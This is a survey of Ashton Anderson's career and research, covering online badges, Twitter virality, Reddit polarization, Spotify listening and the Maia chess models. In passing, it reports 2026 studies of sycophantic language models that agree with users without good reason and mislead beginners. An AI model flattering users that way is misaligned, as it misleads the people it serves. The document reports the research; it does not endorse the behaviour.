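# Ashton Anderson's career and research in computational social science and AI

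## Education, appointments and collaborators

Ashton Anderson is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, where he runs the Computational Social Science Lab (CSSLab). Computational social science uses large digital records and computational methods to study social behaviour. Early in his career, Anderson mostly used records from websites to study how people judge one another, share things and respond to rewards. He now describes his subject as "human-centered AI", meaning AI designed around the people who use it. He also leads the Maia project, which develops chess programs that predict the move a person would play instead of looking for the best one.

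In papers from 2026, Anderson, the doctoral student Jessica Bo and others studied how sycophantic language models, which agree with their users without good reason, mislead beginners trying to solve problems. He, the philosopher Karina Vold and others argued for language models optimized for people's well-being. He also worked that year on a new neural network design for chess and a study of people's relationships with AI companions.

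### McGill and Stanford

Anderson studied software engineering at McGill University in Montreal from 2004 to 2008, then took a master's degree in computer science at Stanford (2008–2010) under Yoav Shoham. The CV he kept as a doctoral student lists his specialization as algorithmic game theory. Game theory models situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others choose. Its algorithmic branch studies how to compute the likely outcomes and how to design rules that lead self-interested people to produce the result the designer wants. Anderson wrote his first listed paper, *Internal Implementation* (2010), with Shoham and Alon Altman during this period.

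Anderson began his doctorate in September 2010 under Jure Leskovec, who had joined the department a year earlier, according to Stanford University's *Jure Leskovec* page. Leskovec applies machine learning to very large networks, such as those of proteins in a cell or people in a society. He later helped pioneer graph neural networks, which learn from both items and the links between them. Stanford also notes that he was chief scientist at the image-sharing company Pinterest.

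In his thesis, *Reputation and incentives in online social systems*, Anderson (2016) first studied how one user of a site evaluates another, and found that the similarity and relative status of the two people affect the evaluation. He then predicted how a community combines many such evaluations into one opinion of a person. In the last part, he modelled badges, the small awards that sites give for activity, as incentives that steer what users do. His training in game theory is easy to recognize in this part. Shoham remained one of his thesis advisors, alongside the computational linguist Dan Jurafsky. Stanford's library dates the thesis to 2016, while the University of Toronto gives 2015 as the year of the degree.

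### Internships and company data

Companies hold most records of online behaviour, and from 2011 Anderson spent his summers working at such companies. That year he was at Yahoo! Research in New York under Duncan Watts, a sociologist and network scientist. In 2012 he worked under Sharad Goel at Microsoft Research in the same city. His CV lists papers and internships separately, so they have to be matched by dates and co-authors. Watts and Goel both co-wrote *Political Ideology and Racial Preferences in Online Dating* (2014) and *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (2015), a study of how content spreads from person to person, with him. The two papers very probably grew out of these summers, but because Watts and Goel worked on both, neither paper can be assigned to a particular internship.

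Anderson spent the summer of 2013 at Google under Andrew Tomkins. The two wrote *The Dynamics of Repeat Consumption* (2014), on how people return to things they have already consumed, with two other co-authors, neither of them among Anderson's usual Stanford collaborators. From 2013 Anderson also worked on contract for LinkedIn, which fits the subject of *Global Diffusion via Cascading Invitations* (2015), growth through members who invite new members. He spent the summer of 2014 at Facebook under Lada Adamic, but his publication list contains no paper with her.

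Some of these collaborations continued long after the internships. Anderson published again with Watts and Jake Hofman, another author of the virality study, in 2016 and 2021. Hofman also co-wrote *ChatBench* (2025), which moves from testing language models on fixed questions towards testing people and models working together.

### Microsoft Research and Toronto

From 2015 to 2017 Anderson was a postdoctoral researcher in the computational social science group at Microsoft Research in New York. In a 2020 episode of the Microsoft Research Podcast, Siddhartha Sen, a researcher at the lab, described its separate groups for machine learning, computational social science, economics and computation, and fairness and ethics, as well as his own work on computer systems. Anderson's papers from his years there include one on the limits to prediction in complex social systems and an audit of whether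 search engines satisfy some demographic groups better than others.

Anderson joined the University of Toronto as an assistant professor in 2017 and is now an associate professor. Some biographies still give the earlier rank, including one from CS-Can/Info-Can, a Canadian computer science organization, and the text beneath the correct title in his university profile. The university's media directory lists him in the Department of Computer and Mathematical Sciences at the Scarborough campus. Anderson lists his department as Computer Science, where his lab is also based.

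Anderson has been a Faculty Affiliate at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Ontario, since 2017. According to the institute, affiliates hold their primary appointments at institutions across the province, take part in its programmes and have access to its facilities and computing resources. Faculty Members, who have closer ties to the institute, get priority on high-performance computing and desk space for their labs, and can supervise postdoctoral researchers there.

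Anderson has also been a Research Lead since 21 September 2022 at the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, a University of Toronto network of researchers who study the social effects of technologies such as AI. He has co-written papers with two of the other Research Leads there, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht (on polarized news sharing and on sycophancy) and Vold (on well-being and on aligning AI with human values).

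### Jon Kleinberg and Siddhartha Sen

Jon Kleinberg is a professor of computer science at Cornell University, known for his work on algorithms and networks, including an early method for ranking web pages by the links between them. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Jon Kleinberg* page, he has also analysed the role of algorithms in decisions in areas such as hiring and criminal justice. He and Anderson first published together in 2012, when they wrote a paper with Leskovec and Dan Huttenlocher on how the similarity of two users affects the way they evaluate each other online. The four wrote five papers together between 2012 and 2015, the last with a fifth author.

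Anderson and Kleinberg continued to collaborate after Anderson's doctorate, but on a different subject. In 2016, they and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan published *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, which used chess to study when people make mistakes. Anderson was therefore using chess in his research four years before the first paper from the Maia AI project. He had also played competitively as a junior, winning his provincial age-group championship several times and qualifying for the 2002 World Youth Championships.

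Sen is a principal researcher at Microsoft Research in New York, where he leads a group on AI and computer systems. His early research was on distributed systems and data structures, according to Microsoft Research, and he has a doctorate from Princeton. His work with Anderson started with a conversation between the two, who shared a passion for chess, according to Microsoft Research's *Maia* page. Computers had surpassed human players years before, and the two wondered whether people could get more from chess programs than losing to them and being shown the best move without an explanation. Sen's interest went beyond chess, which he presented in the 2020 podcast as one case in a research programme on combining human and machine solutions, and an unusual one because people still play the game even though machines play it far better.

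Anderson, Kleinberg and Sen published their first joint paper in 2020, with Anderson's doctoral student Reid McIlroy-Young as first author. The three have since published six more together, all on chess or on AI that imitates particular people. Microsoft contributed funding as well as Sen's time. A Microsoft Research award and two Canadian public grants supported Anderson's work, according to *To err is not just human*, a University of Toronto news story about Maia.

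### The Computational Social Science Lab

The Computational Social Science Lab describes its field as the intersection of AI, data and society. Its members analyse large web datasets, run randomized experiments online, and develop machine learning methods. Their subjects include algorithmic bias and recommender systems, the programs that choose what a user sees next.

The Computational Social Science Lab's published work has moved toward AI, as has Anderson's own. In 2021 the lab's blog covered political polarization and music sharing on Reddit. Isaac Waller and Anderson published the polarization study in *Nature* that year. Most of the graduate students the lab now lists work on AI. Bo studies how people and AI interact, Harsh Kumar studies the use of generative AI for social good, and Difan Jiao studies mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Zhenwei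 Tang, whose listed topic is using language models to teach and explain, is first author on the paper about the second version of Maia.

Marc-Etienne Brunet, a former member of the group, completed a doctorate in 2024 on explanations for machine learning systems. He published with Anderson and the machine learning researcher Richard Zemel from 2019, starting with a paper on the sources of bias in word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. McIlroy-Young, also a former member, took a postdoctoral post at Harvard on fairness problems, according to the GitHub profile reidmcy.

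Most of the Computational Social Science Lab's public software is for chess. On GitHub, the lab has released the original Maia, its successor Maia-2 and the code for a website where people can play and train with the models. It has also released software from research on chess programs that cooperate with weaker partners. Outsiders can therefore run and test the chess models themselves, which is seldom possible with research that uses a company's private records.

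### Ideas behind the research

Much of Anderson's early work consists of observational studies, in which the researcher analyses recorded behaviour without assigning anyone to a condition. Such studies can cover many people acting as they normally would, but they make it hard to establish cause and effect. For example, if people who read a site's weekly email visit more often than people who do not, the email may bring them back, or keen users may be more likely to read it.

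A little notation makes the problem exact. Let T be 1 for people who read the email and 0 for the rest. Let Y₁ be the number of visits a person would make after reading it, and Y₀ the number without it. Only one of the two is ever visible for any one person. Writing E for an average, the difference in the records breaks into two parts:

E[Y₁ | T=1] − E[Y₀ | T=0] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | T=1] + (E[Y₀ | T=1] − E[Y₀ | T=0])

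The first part on the right is the email's effect on its readers. The part in brackets is the gap that would have existed anyway, because readers and non-readers are different people. A researcher with observational data can try to shrink this gap by comparing similar users, but unrecorded differences may remain.

In a randomized experiment, the researcher decides by chance who gets the email, so the groups differ only by accident and the bracketed part averages out to zero. Websites constantly run such experiments, called A/B tests. Sen said on the Microsoft Research Podcast that they work "because they randomize what people see", which avoids bias and confounding. Sen also called them risky and costly, since they expose real users to the untested version. A middle option is to compare behaviour before and after a platform changes a rule for everyone, as Anderson, Kristina Gligorić and Robert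 West did with Twitter's switch from 140 to 280 characters. West also co-authored Anderson's later work on training language models.

The work on chess and language models uses machine learning. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To make one imitate people, researchers collect examples of a situation s and the action a that a person took in it. The network assigns a probability p(a | s) to every available action, and training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of −log p(a | s) over all the examples, which makes the choices that people made more probable. This procedure does not favour good choices over bad ones. If players of a certain strength often make the same mistake in the same kind of position, a well-trained network makes it too.

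Reinforcement learning works without such examples. The system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its weights to collect more reward on average. AlphaZero, the chess program that the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned this way by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Maia's developers explain in Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess* that they trained an open-source version of AlphaZero on human games instead. The two systems use much the same software, but their training has different aims. A system trained to win can become very strong while playing in ways that people find hard to follow.

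In this literature, "behavioural alignment" means making an AI system's individual decisions match people's. In AI safety, "alignment" more often refers to systems that serve people's values or interests, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. A chess model that gives away its queen exactly where a beginner would is well aligned with the beginner's behaviour, but the move is worthless as advice. Anderson argues that Maia's match with human play is useful for teaching. He told the University of Toronto that existing engines list every departure from machine-like precision and "can't separate out what you should work on". Sen was more cautious in 2020 and called the prediction of human moves "a small building block" towards an AI teacher. Accurate prediction alone does not show whether players who train with such a model improve faster.

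## Studies of behaviour recorded on online platforms

### Badges on Stack Overflow and Coursera

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, awards badges to users who reach set totals, such as 600 votes on questions. In *Steering User Behavior with Badges* (2013), Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues modelled how a badge might change what users do before they earn it.

In the model, each user has a preferred mix of activities, written as a probability distribution p over what to do next. The options are the site's activities, such as asking, answering and voting, plus a "life-action" that stands for everything the user does elsewhere. A user can choose a different mix x, at a cost g(x, p) that grows with the distance between the two. If a is the user's tally of actions so far, the user's utility is:

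U(a) = Σ_b I_b(a)·V_b + θ·Σ_i x_i·U(a + e_i) − g(x, p)

The first term adds up the values V_b of the badges the user already holds (I_b(a) is 1 for those and 0 for the rest). The second term is the expected utility after the next action, where a + e_i is the tally after one more action of type i, and θ is the probability that the user stays to take another action.

The model is solved backwards from the threshold. Once users have the badge, they have no reason to depart from p. Just before the threshold, the reward is close enough to outweigh their reluctance to change habits. Further back, users may well leave before earning the badge, so it influences them less. The model therefore predicts that users shift increasingly towards the rewarded activity as they approach the threshold, then return to their usual mix. The extra effort comes partly from other activities on the site and partly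 from time spent elsewhere.

To test this, the researchers used Stack Overflow's complete activity log from July 2008 to December 2010. They studied the Electorate badge, awarded for 600 votes on questions, and the Civic Duty badge, awarded for 300 votes of any kind. For winners who had been active at least 60 days before and after the award, they averaged activity on each day relative to the award date. Votes that counted towards the badge rose substantially before the award and almost immediately afterwards fell back to near their earlier level. Most other activity stayed steady, but people close to the Electorate badge voted less on answers. Users' votes on questions were also more positive before they won Electorate than after, so the badge may have affected the quality of votes as well as their number.

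The group later designed its own badges for the forum of a machine learning course on Coursera, an online education platform. In *Engaging with Massive Online Courses* (2014), they compared the course's third run, which had badges, with two earlier runs without them. Among students who voted on posts, the share who voted at least 100 times was ten times larger in the third run. Reading, which also earned badges, increased similarly. Students could not earn badges just by writing many posts or comments, and writing hardly changed. This difference suggests that the badges caused the increases, but the runs had different students.

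In the third run, the researchers also randomly varied how students saw the badges. Students who saw a "badge ladder", which showed the next badges and the number of actions still needed, were more active than students who did not (p = 0.036; a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the ladder had no effect). There was weaker evidence for an effect of displaying badge counts at the top of the page or beside authors' names (p = 0.095 for each). None of the three results would pass a strict correction for multiple comparisons, which would require a p-value below about 0.017. Every student could earn badges, so the experiment tested how they were presented, not the effect of having them.

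### The phantom steering criticism

Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *The phantom steering effect in Q&A websites*, showed that lining up users by the day of their award creates a bump in activity even if nobody cares about the badge, because a running total is more likely to cross a threshold on a busy day than on a quiet one. If a person's daily counts are independent, with mean μ and variance σ², the expected count on the day of the award is μ + σ²/μ for a high threshold. For example, someone who casts ten votes on half of all days and none on the others averages five a day, with a variance of 25. That person can only win the badge on a ten-vote day, which matches the formula's result of 5 + 25/5 = 10.

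This artefact cannot explain the whole pattern. If activity on each day were independent of other days, the artefact would raise the count only on the award day, not gradually over the days before it. If people were active in spells, it would also raise the count on neighbouring days, but on both sides of the award day, whereas voting on Stack Overflow dropped sharply afterwards.

The more damaging result for the 2013 study is Hoernle and colleagues' estimate that most people who won the Electorate badge did not respond to it. They fitted a statistical model to the daily activity of 5,701 winners, using data from 2017 to 2019. The version that fitted best allowed some people to respond to the badge and others to ignore it. It classed 63.2% as not responding. Another 19.8% did more on the days they were active and then went back to a steady rate, while 13.5% also became active on more days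 and almost stopped after winning. The remaining 3.5% changed only how often they were active. For the privileges that come with 1,000 reputation points, about 96% did not respond. In a survey of 70 Stack Overflow users, 24.2% named badges as a reason for taking part.

These shares come from one site and from later years than the original data, so they may not hold for 2008–2010. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020) found the same rise and fall for editing badges on Stack Overflow and two related sites, but it also lined up users by award day, so its curves contain the same artefact. The evidence still supports a narrower claim than the one from 2013, namely that badges change the behaviour of a minority of users, sometimes by a lot, and that this minority produces most of the rise in the average.

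### How content spreads on Twitter

People often say that a popular video "went viral", as if it had passed from person to person like a disease. It could equally have become popular because one celebrity posted it to millions of followers. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, which appeared online in 2015, proposed a measure that tells these cases apart. They drew each item's spread as a tree, with a line from every person who posted it to the person they got it from. The structural virality of a tree T with n people is the mean distance between all pairs:

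ν(T) = (1 / (n(n − 1))) · Σ_i Σ_j d_ij

Here d_ij is the number of steps along the tree from person i to person j. If one of five people reaches the other four directly, in a single broadcast, four pairs are one step apart and the other six are two steps apart, so the average is 16/10 = 1.6. If the item instead passes down a chain of five, the ten distances add up to 20 and the average is 2.0. The gap grows quickly with size, and for 100 people the average is 1.98 for a single broadcast and about 33.7 for a chain.

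Counting the generations in the tree would be simpler, but a huge broadcast with one long branch would then look viral. The average distance from the first person can also mislead, because it is high when an item travels down a long path and then reaches nearly everyone through one famous account. Averaging the distance between all pairs of people deals with both cases, although two large broadcasts joined by a long path would still get a misleadingly high score.

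The researchers traced about a billion such trees on Twitter, using links to news, videos, images and petitions that people posted between July 2011 and June 2012. The average tree had 1.3 people. Only about one in 4,000 reached 100 people, which left 219,855 large trees to study. These ranged from almost pure broadcasts to long branching structures, with every mixture in between.

A tree's size was at most weakly correlated with its structural virality, with correlations of 0.2 for news, 0.04 for petitions and close to zero for images and videos. Even among images and videos with 10,000 or more reposts, the median structural virality was below 3. Petitions spread more from person to person, with medians between 7 and 8. Goel and colleagues concluded that popularity depends mostly on the size of the largest single broadcast.

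They also simulated over 100 billion cascades on artificial networks of 25 million people. A simple contagion model came close to the real data when a few people had enormous followings and each item was only weakly infectious. It reproduced how rarely items became popular and how weakly size and structure were related, but not the full variety of structures. Explaining even the largest cascades therefore did not require the popular idea of a "tipping point", beyond which content spreads explosively.

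Some connections in the trees were inferred. When someone reposted a link without giving credit, the researchers assumed that it came from the account they followed that had posted it most recently. They estimated that this rule was right 79% of the time, and that about 95% of all connections in the trees were correct. Twitter's records also do not show when people found the same video by email or on Facebook, but a separate analysis of long hashtags, which seldom spread outside Twitter, gave similar results.

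### Political polarization on Reddit

Reddit consists of thousands of communities, called subreddits, whose members use pseudonyms and seldom state their politics. Waller and Anderson (2020) inferred each subreddit's political leaning from who commented there, using 5.1 billion comments by 34.7 million people from 2005 to 2018. They reported this work in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, the manuscript of their 2021 *Nature* article.

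They adapted the method behind word embeddings, treating communities as the words and users as the contexts in which they occur. Communities with similar commenters get similar lists of numbers, or vectors, whatever language they use. They placed 10,006 communities, which accounted for 95.4% of all comments, in a space of 150 dimensions.

To find the left–right direction in this space, the researchers took the difference between the vectors of two communities that differ mainly in politics, r/democrats and r/Conservative. A program then found nine similar pairs, such as the question-and-answer forums for Clinton and Trump supporters, and the researchers averaged the ten differences to get the partisan axis. A community's partisan score is its position along this axis, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The scores correlated strongly with the affiliations that political communities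 stated in their descriptions (r = 0.92). For city communities, they correlated more weakly with the 2016 vote (r = 0.39).

Waller and Anderson measured polarization as the average distance of political comments from the centre, giving each comment the score of its community. This average stayed between 1.08 and 1.28 from 2012 to the end of 2015. It then rose to 1.86 in November 2016, the month of the US presidential election, and did not fall below 1.44 before the data ended. The share of political comments in far-left and far-right communities rose from 2.8% in January 2015 to 24.8% in November 2016. The increase in polarization was entirely on the right, where the average rose from 2.12 to 3.55 in the year to the election, while on the left it went from 1.60 to 1.57.

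Such a rise could occur because existing users move towards the extremes or because newcomers start there. Before 2016, only 1.9% to 3.3% of users moved outwards by at least one standard deviation over 12 months, but this share peaked at 11.3% in November 2016. The researchers also calculated how polarization would have changed if the people who first commented on politics in 2016 had been only as polarized as the 2015 average. The actual rise was 2.17 times as large, so newcomers' greater polarization accounts for about 54% of the rise, although they contributed only 38% of that year's political activity.

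In the University of Toronto's *Influx of right-wing users led to much greater Reddit polarization before 2016*, Anderson said that some existing users had polarized but that "the effect was really driven by new users". The figures support a weaker claim. Newcomers had a disproportionate influence, but a little under half of the rise in polarization remains when they are excluded, and users from every earlier year became more polarized at the same time. "New" also means new to political communities, so some of these people may have used Reddit for years. Others may have opened a second account.

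The method detects people moving between communities but not changes of opinion within one. Each community has a single score for the whole period, so the method would miss a subreddit that became more extreme, or a member whose views hardened but who kept commenting in the same places. Reddit did little to personalize what users saw during these years, so its records reflect people's own choices fairly well but are a poor guide to sites where an algorithm selects the content.

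### Recommendation and listening on Spotify

On the music service Spotify, people both choose songs themselves and listen to what an algorithm picks. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, compared the two kinds of listening, using records of over 100 million users from July 2019. They represented songs as vectors so that songs that often share a playlist lie close together, then gave each user a generalist-specialist score:

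GS = (1 / Σ_j w_j) · Σ_j w_j · cos(s_j, μ)

Here s_j is the vector of song j, w_j is the number of times the user played it, and μ is the average of the user's song vectors, weighted by plays. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows, so a high score means narrow listening. Someone who plays a single song scores 1, and someone who plays two songs equally often scores about 0.71 if the songs' vectors are equally long and at right angles.

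The vast majority of users listened to less diverse music through algorithmic recommendations than when they chose it themselves. People whose listening became more diverse between July 2018 and July 2019 also shifted away from algorithmic playlists and radio. Among the most active users of the free version, extreme generalists, who had the most diverse listening, were 35 percentage points more likely to become paying subscribers within a year than extreme specialists, who had the least diverse.

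These findings do not establish that recommendations narrow people's taste. Users may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want something new, in which case the gap reflects their purpose rather than the algorithm's influence. Keen music lovers may also both listen widely and be willing to pay, without one causing the other. Anderson and colleagues noted these possibilities and left the question of cause open.

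Anderson and his coauthors also ran a randomized experiment with 540,000 users, varying how Spotify ordered the songs in seven playlists. Ranking songs by similarity to the user's taste instead of by popularity increased plays by 25.7% among specialists and 10.0% among generalists. Specialists therefore responded more to personalized rankings, but the experiment did not test whether such rankings make people's listening narrower over time.

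In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment on Spotify to test how personalized podcast recommendations affect the diversity of listening. Both groups received recommendations, but only one group's were personalized. Personalization increased listening and made each user's choices less varied. This makes it more plausible that personalized recommendations also reduce diversity in music listening, though people may choose songs and podcasts differently.

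### Where records suffice and where they do not

Platform records are most useful for describing what happened, especially when the events are rare. Goel and colleagues needed about a billion trees to find their large ones, far more than any experiment could produce, and they mainly studied the shape of those trees rather than its cause. Records can also narrow the explanations for events that nobody could randomize, such as an election.

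A randomized experiment is the right way to test whether a badge or a recommendation changes behaviour. To test badges, researchers could withhold them from a random group of users, which the Coursera experiment did not do.

Access to the data also affects how far others can check the results. Stack Overflow gave Hoernle and colleagues the activity data they used in their criticism. The Reddit comments were publicly available, and *Capturing Dynamics in Online Public Discourse* (2023) extended Waller and Anderson's method to June 2022 to study discussions of universal basic income. Spotify's listening histories are private. Anderson also studies online chess games, another large record of individual decisions.

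## Chess models that predict what people will play

### When people make mistakes

Records of human decisions usually show what someone chose, but not whether the choice was right. Chess positions with six or fewer pieces are an exception because computers have solved them all, working backwards from finished games to determine whether the player to move wins, draws or loses if both sides play perfectly. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used these solutions to identify blunders, which they defined as moves that worsened the player's result, for example by turning a win into a draw. They left out lost positions, where no move can make things worse. This gave them 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an online chess server and 880,000 by top tournament players.

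The researchers then asked whether skill, remaining time or the difficulty of the position best predicted a blunder. They measured skill by Elo rating, a number that goes up when a player wins and down when the player loses. If a win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point, a player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player rated 400 points above their opponent scores an average of 0.91 points per game. Most amateurs are rated between 1000 and 2000, and only a handful of people are rated above 2800.

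The simplest measure of difficulty was the share of legal moves that are blunders, written β. Someone who moved at random would blunder with probability β. If players are instead c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, the probability becomes:

β / (c − (c − 1)β)

This formula fitted the records well, with c about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. When half the legal moves are blunders, it gives error rates of about 6% and 1%.

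Difficulty was by far the best predictor of blunders. On a set of amateur decisions, half of them blunders, predictions from difficulty alone were 75% accurate, compared with 55% for the players' ratings, 53% for the time remaining and 50% for guessing. Adding ratings and time to difficulty did not improve accuracy. Players rated 1200 blundered less often than players rated 1800 who faced positions with a β 0.2 higher.

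Skill still matters, although difficulty has an advantage as a predictor because positions vary enormously in how dangerous they are. When Anderson and colleagues compared people facing the same position, ratings predicted blunders with 62% accuracy, and time did so with 54%. They also found a few common positions in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, for no apparent strategic reason. These results all come from positions with few pieces, and the amateurs had only three minutes each for the whole game, so the relative importance of skill, time and difficulty may differ in slower games or on a crowded board.

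### Why a weakened engine does not play like a person

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen, Kleinberg and Anderson, 2020) addresses the problem of predicting which move a person will choose, which is harder than recognizing that a position is dangerous. Chess suited this problem because programs already played better than any human, so lack of strength would not stop them from imitating players at any level. Chess sites also record huge numbers of decisions with their full context, by players from beginners to world champions. The researchers used games from Lichess, a free site where people had played over a billion games. The average rating there was 1525, and 10% of players were above 2000.

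Chess sites usually offer weaker computer opponents by limiting how far ahead a strong program can look. To test whether this makes a program play more like a person, the researchers measured its move-matching accuracy, the share of positions from real games in which it picks the move the person played. They built nine test sets of about 500,000 positions, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. They left out the opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds left on the clock.

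Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, matched 33–41% of people's moves, depending on how far ahead it could look. Every version, including those meant to play weakly, matched strong players better than weak ones. Stopping training early produces weaker versions of Leela, the open-source version of AlphaZero. Leela matched at most 46% of moves, and each version was about equally accurate for players of all levels. A weakened engine may therefore lose as often as a beginner but make quite different mistakes.

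For Maia, the researchers trained nine Leela-style networks, one for each rating band, on 12 million human games each. Each network receives the position and the previous 12 half-moves (single turns by one player) and assigns a probability to every legal move. It does not search through future moves. Search makes an engine much stronger, but it lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Including the earlier moves raised accuracy by about 3 points.

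Maia correctly predicted between 46% and 52.9% of players' moves. The lowest figure, from the 1900 version predicting players rated 1100, equalled the best result of any Stockfish or Leela version. Each Maia version was most accurate near its own rating band, usually one band above it, and less accurate further away. This pattern is the strongest evidence that the models learned what is typical of each level, since a model that had only learned to play well would not show it.

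No model could reach 100% accuracy, so 53% is better than it sounds. If 60% of players at some level choose one move in a position and 40% choose another, the best possible prediction is right 60% of the time. The highest possible accuracy for a model that names a single move is the share of players who choose the most popular move, averaged across positions. Nobody knows that share for most positions, because most occur only once.

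McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a separate network to predict blunders, this time in positions with any number of pieces. They defined a blunder as a move that cut the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, according to Stockfish. Given the board, the ratings and the clock, the network was right 71.7% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of blunders and other moves. This figure is not directly comparable to the 75% in the 2016 study, which used a different definition and different positions.

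### One model for every level

The nine Maia versions were trained separately, so their predictions could be inconsistent from one rating level to the next. For the same position, the 1300 version might predict the right move, the 1400 version a terrible mistake and the 1500 version the right move again. People do not usually improve that way, which makes such predictions a poor basis for teaching. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine versions with a single network that takes both players' ratings and the position as input. The ratings affect which features of the position the network weights most heavily. The researchers trained it on 169 million games, including many between players of unequal strength, which the original Maia's training had excluded.

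The researchers measured consistency by how often the predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating. It did so in 27% of sampled positions with Maia-2 and 1% with the original Maia. The original's low figure is unsurprising, because small accidental differences between its nine separate networks are enough to interrupt a steady rise. An accurate model would also score below 100%, since stronger players did worse in some of the positions from 2016. Maia-2's predictions are smoother, but the test doesn't measure whether they match how real players improve.

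Maia-2 predicts moves only slightly more accurately than the original Maia. Tang and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 53.3% across three groups of players, almost two points more than the best single version of Maia. But the original design has a different version for each skill level. Using the best of the three tested versions for each group raises the original's average to 52.4% and reduces Maia-2's lead to about 0.8 points. Maia-2 still has the advantage of using one network, which is about a quarter of the size of the original nine combined.

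Tang and colleagues also ran a randomized experiment on Lichess, in which people who challenged the program played either Maia or Maia-2. Players asked for a rematch 41.2% of the time against Maia-2 and 40.3% against Maia, so the new model was about as engaging as the old one. The experiment did not measure whether either model helped people play better.

Unlike its predecessor, Maia-2 does not receive earlier moves. Omitting them is reasonable because the best move in chess depends almost entirely on the current position. It also made training faster and let the model work on puzzles that have no move history. Later results showed that past moves affect human choices more than the small amount Tang and colleagues had expected.

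### Maia-3

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, built Maia-3 as a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. A language model splits text into pieces called tokens, and Maia-3 treats each of the 64 squares of the board as a token. In a step called attention, the network updates its information about each square by drawing on the others. The weight that square i gives to square j is proportional to:

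exp(q_i · k_j / √d + B_ij)

Here q_i and k_j are lists of d numbers that the network computes from the contents of the two squares, and the result is large when the lists match. The new part is B_ij, which depends on how the squares are related on the board. Nearby words usually matter most in text, but a chess bishop in one corner can attack the opposite corner and not the square beside it. The network therefore computes B_ij from the whole position, so its values can reflect how the pieces move and can change during the game. In one part of a related network, for example, these values covered many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mainly the king's moves near the end.

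Maia-3 also receives the seven previous positions. In a small version of the model, this raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, while going back 31 positions brought no further gain. The improvement was largest for weaker players. Past moves may reveal a player's plans or habits, which help predict the player's next move even when they are irrelevant to finding the best one.

Accuracies from different test sets cannot be compared. For example, Maia's best result from 2020 (52.9%) is higher than Maia-2's result in the 2026 paper (52.0%), although Maia-2 did better whenever both were tested on the same positions. Monroe and colleagues give figures for all three generations on the same 884,049 positions from fast "blitz" games on Lichess in 2022. The main competing model was Allie, by Yiming Zhang and others, which processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text.

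| Model | Adjustable values | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (version closest to the player's rating) | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

The jump from Maia-2 to Maia-3 has several causes. Maia-2 learned from slower games, which puts it at a disadvantage on a blitz test, and it had no move history. The small version of Maia-3 without history still reached 54.0%, so the history explains only part of the difference. (Monroe and colleagues list the original Maia as having no history either, which contradicts the 2020 paper.)

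Maia-3 improved most on earlier models when predicting the moves of very strong players, where it beat the best rival that did not use search by up to 5 points. For weaker players, accuracy seems to level off at around 50%. Monroe and colleagues think this is because weak play is simple but inconsistent, which leaves little for a better model to learn.

The same design also added over 100 Elo points to Leela, an engine built to win. Leela later beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments.

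### Recognizing and imitating individual players

A rating band contains thousands of people with different habits. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022), McIlroy-Young, Anderson and others tried to identify players from their moves alone, using a method adapted from voice recognition of speakers. A transformer turns each player's games into a list of numbers, and players with similar styles get similar lists. According to Monroe and colleagues, the method can reliably identify people from a few games.

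The group also trained Maia further on the games of one person at a time, which improved its predictions of that person's moves. Their later system, Maia4All (2025), needs only a few games because it starts from the habits of similar "prototype" players. One can also use models of individuals to identify who played a set of anonymous games, by checking which person's model assigns the highest probability to the moves. Someone who plays under a pseudonym could be recognized this way.

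In *Mimetic Models* (2022), McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg, Sen, Anderson and colleagues examined the ethics of such systems, including some of their own. They define a mimetic model as an algorithm that learns from one person's data and simulates how that person would behave in new situations. They distinguish the target, whom the model imitates, from the model's creator, its operator and the people who interact with it. Many of the problems arise when these are different people, because the target may gain nothing from the model and may not know it exists.

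One of their examples is a chess player preparing for a tournament. Players already study their opponents' published games, but with a mimetic model they could practise against an imitation of the opponent, take back moves to try others, or have a superhuman engine search for weaknesses. In 2022 it was not yet known whether this works better than ordinary preparation. If it does, players without such models would be at a disadvantage. They also describe a job applicant who rehearses with a model of the interviewer and learns what impresses that person without revealing anything in return. They argue that such uses may require the target's consent even if all the data were public.

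A model could also replace the person it imitates. A tutoring company might use a model of a popular tutor while the tutor is ill, then decide it no longer needs the tutor. Chess champions who charge for games could lose income to imitations of themselves. Better models do not solve these problems and may make some worse. People can dismiss the errors of a crude imitation, but if a usually accurate model produces something offensive, they may blame the person it imitates. Impersonation also becomes more dangerous when a scammer's program can keep up a long conversation in someone else's style.

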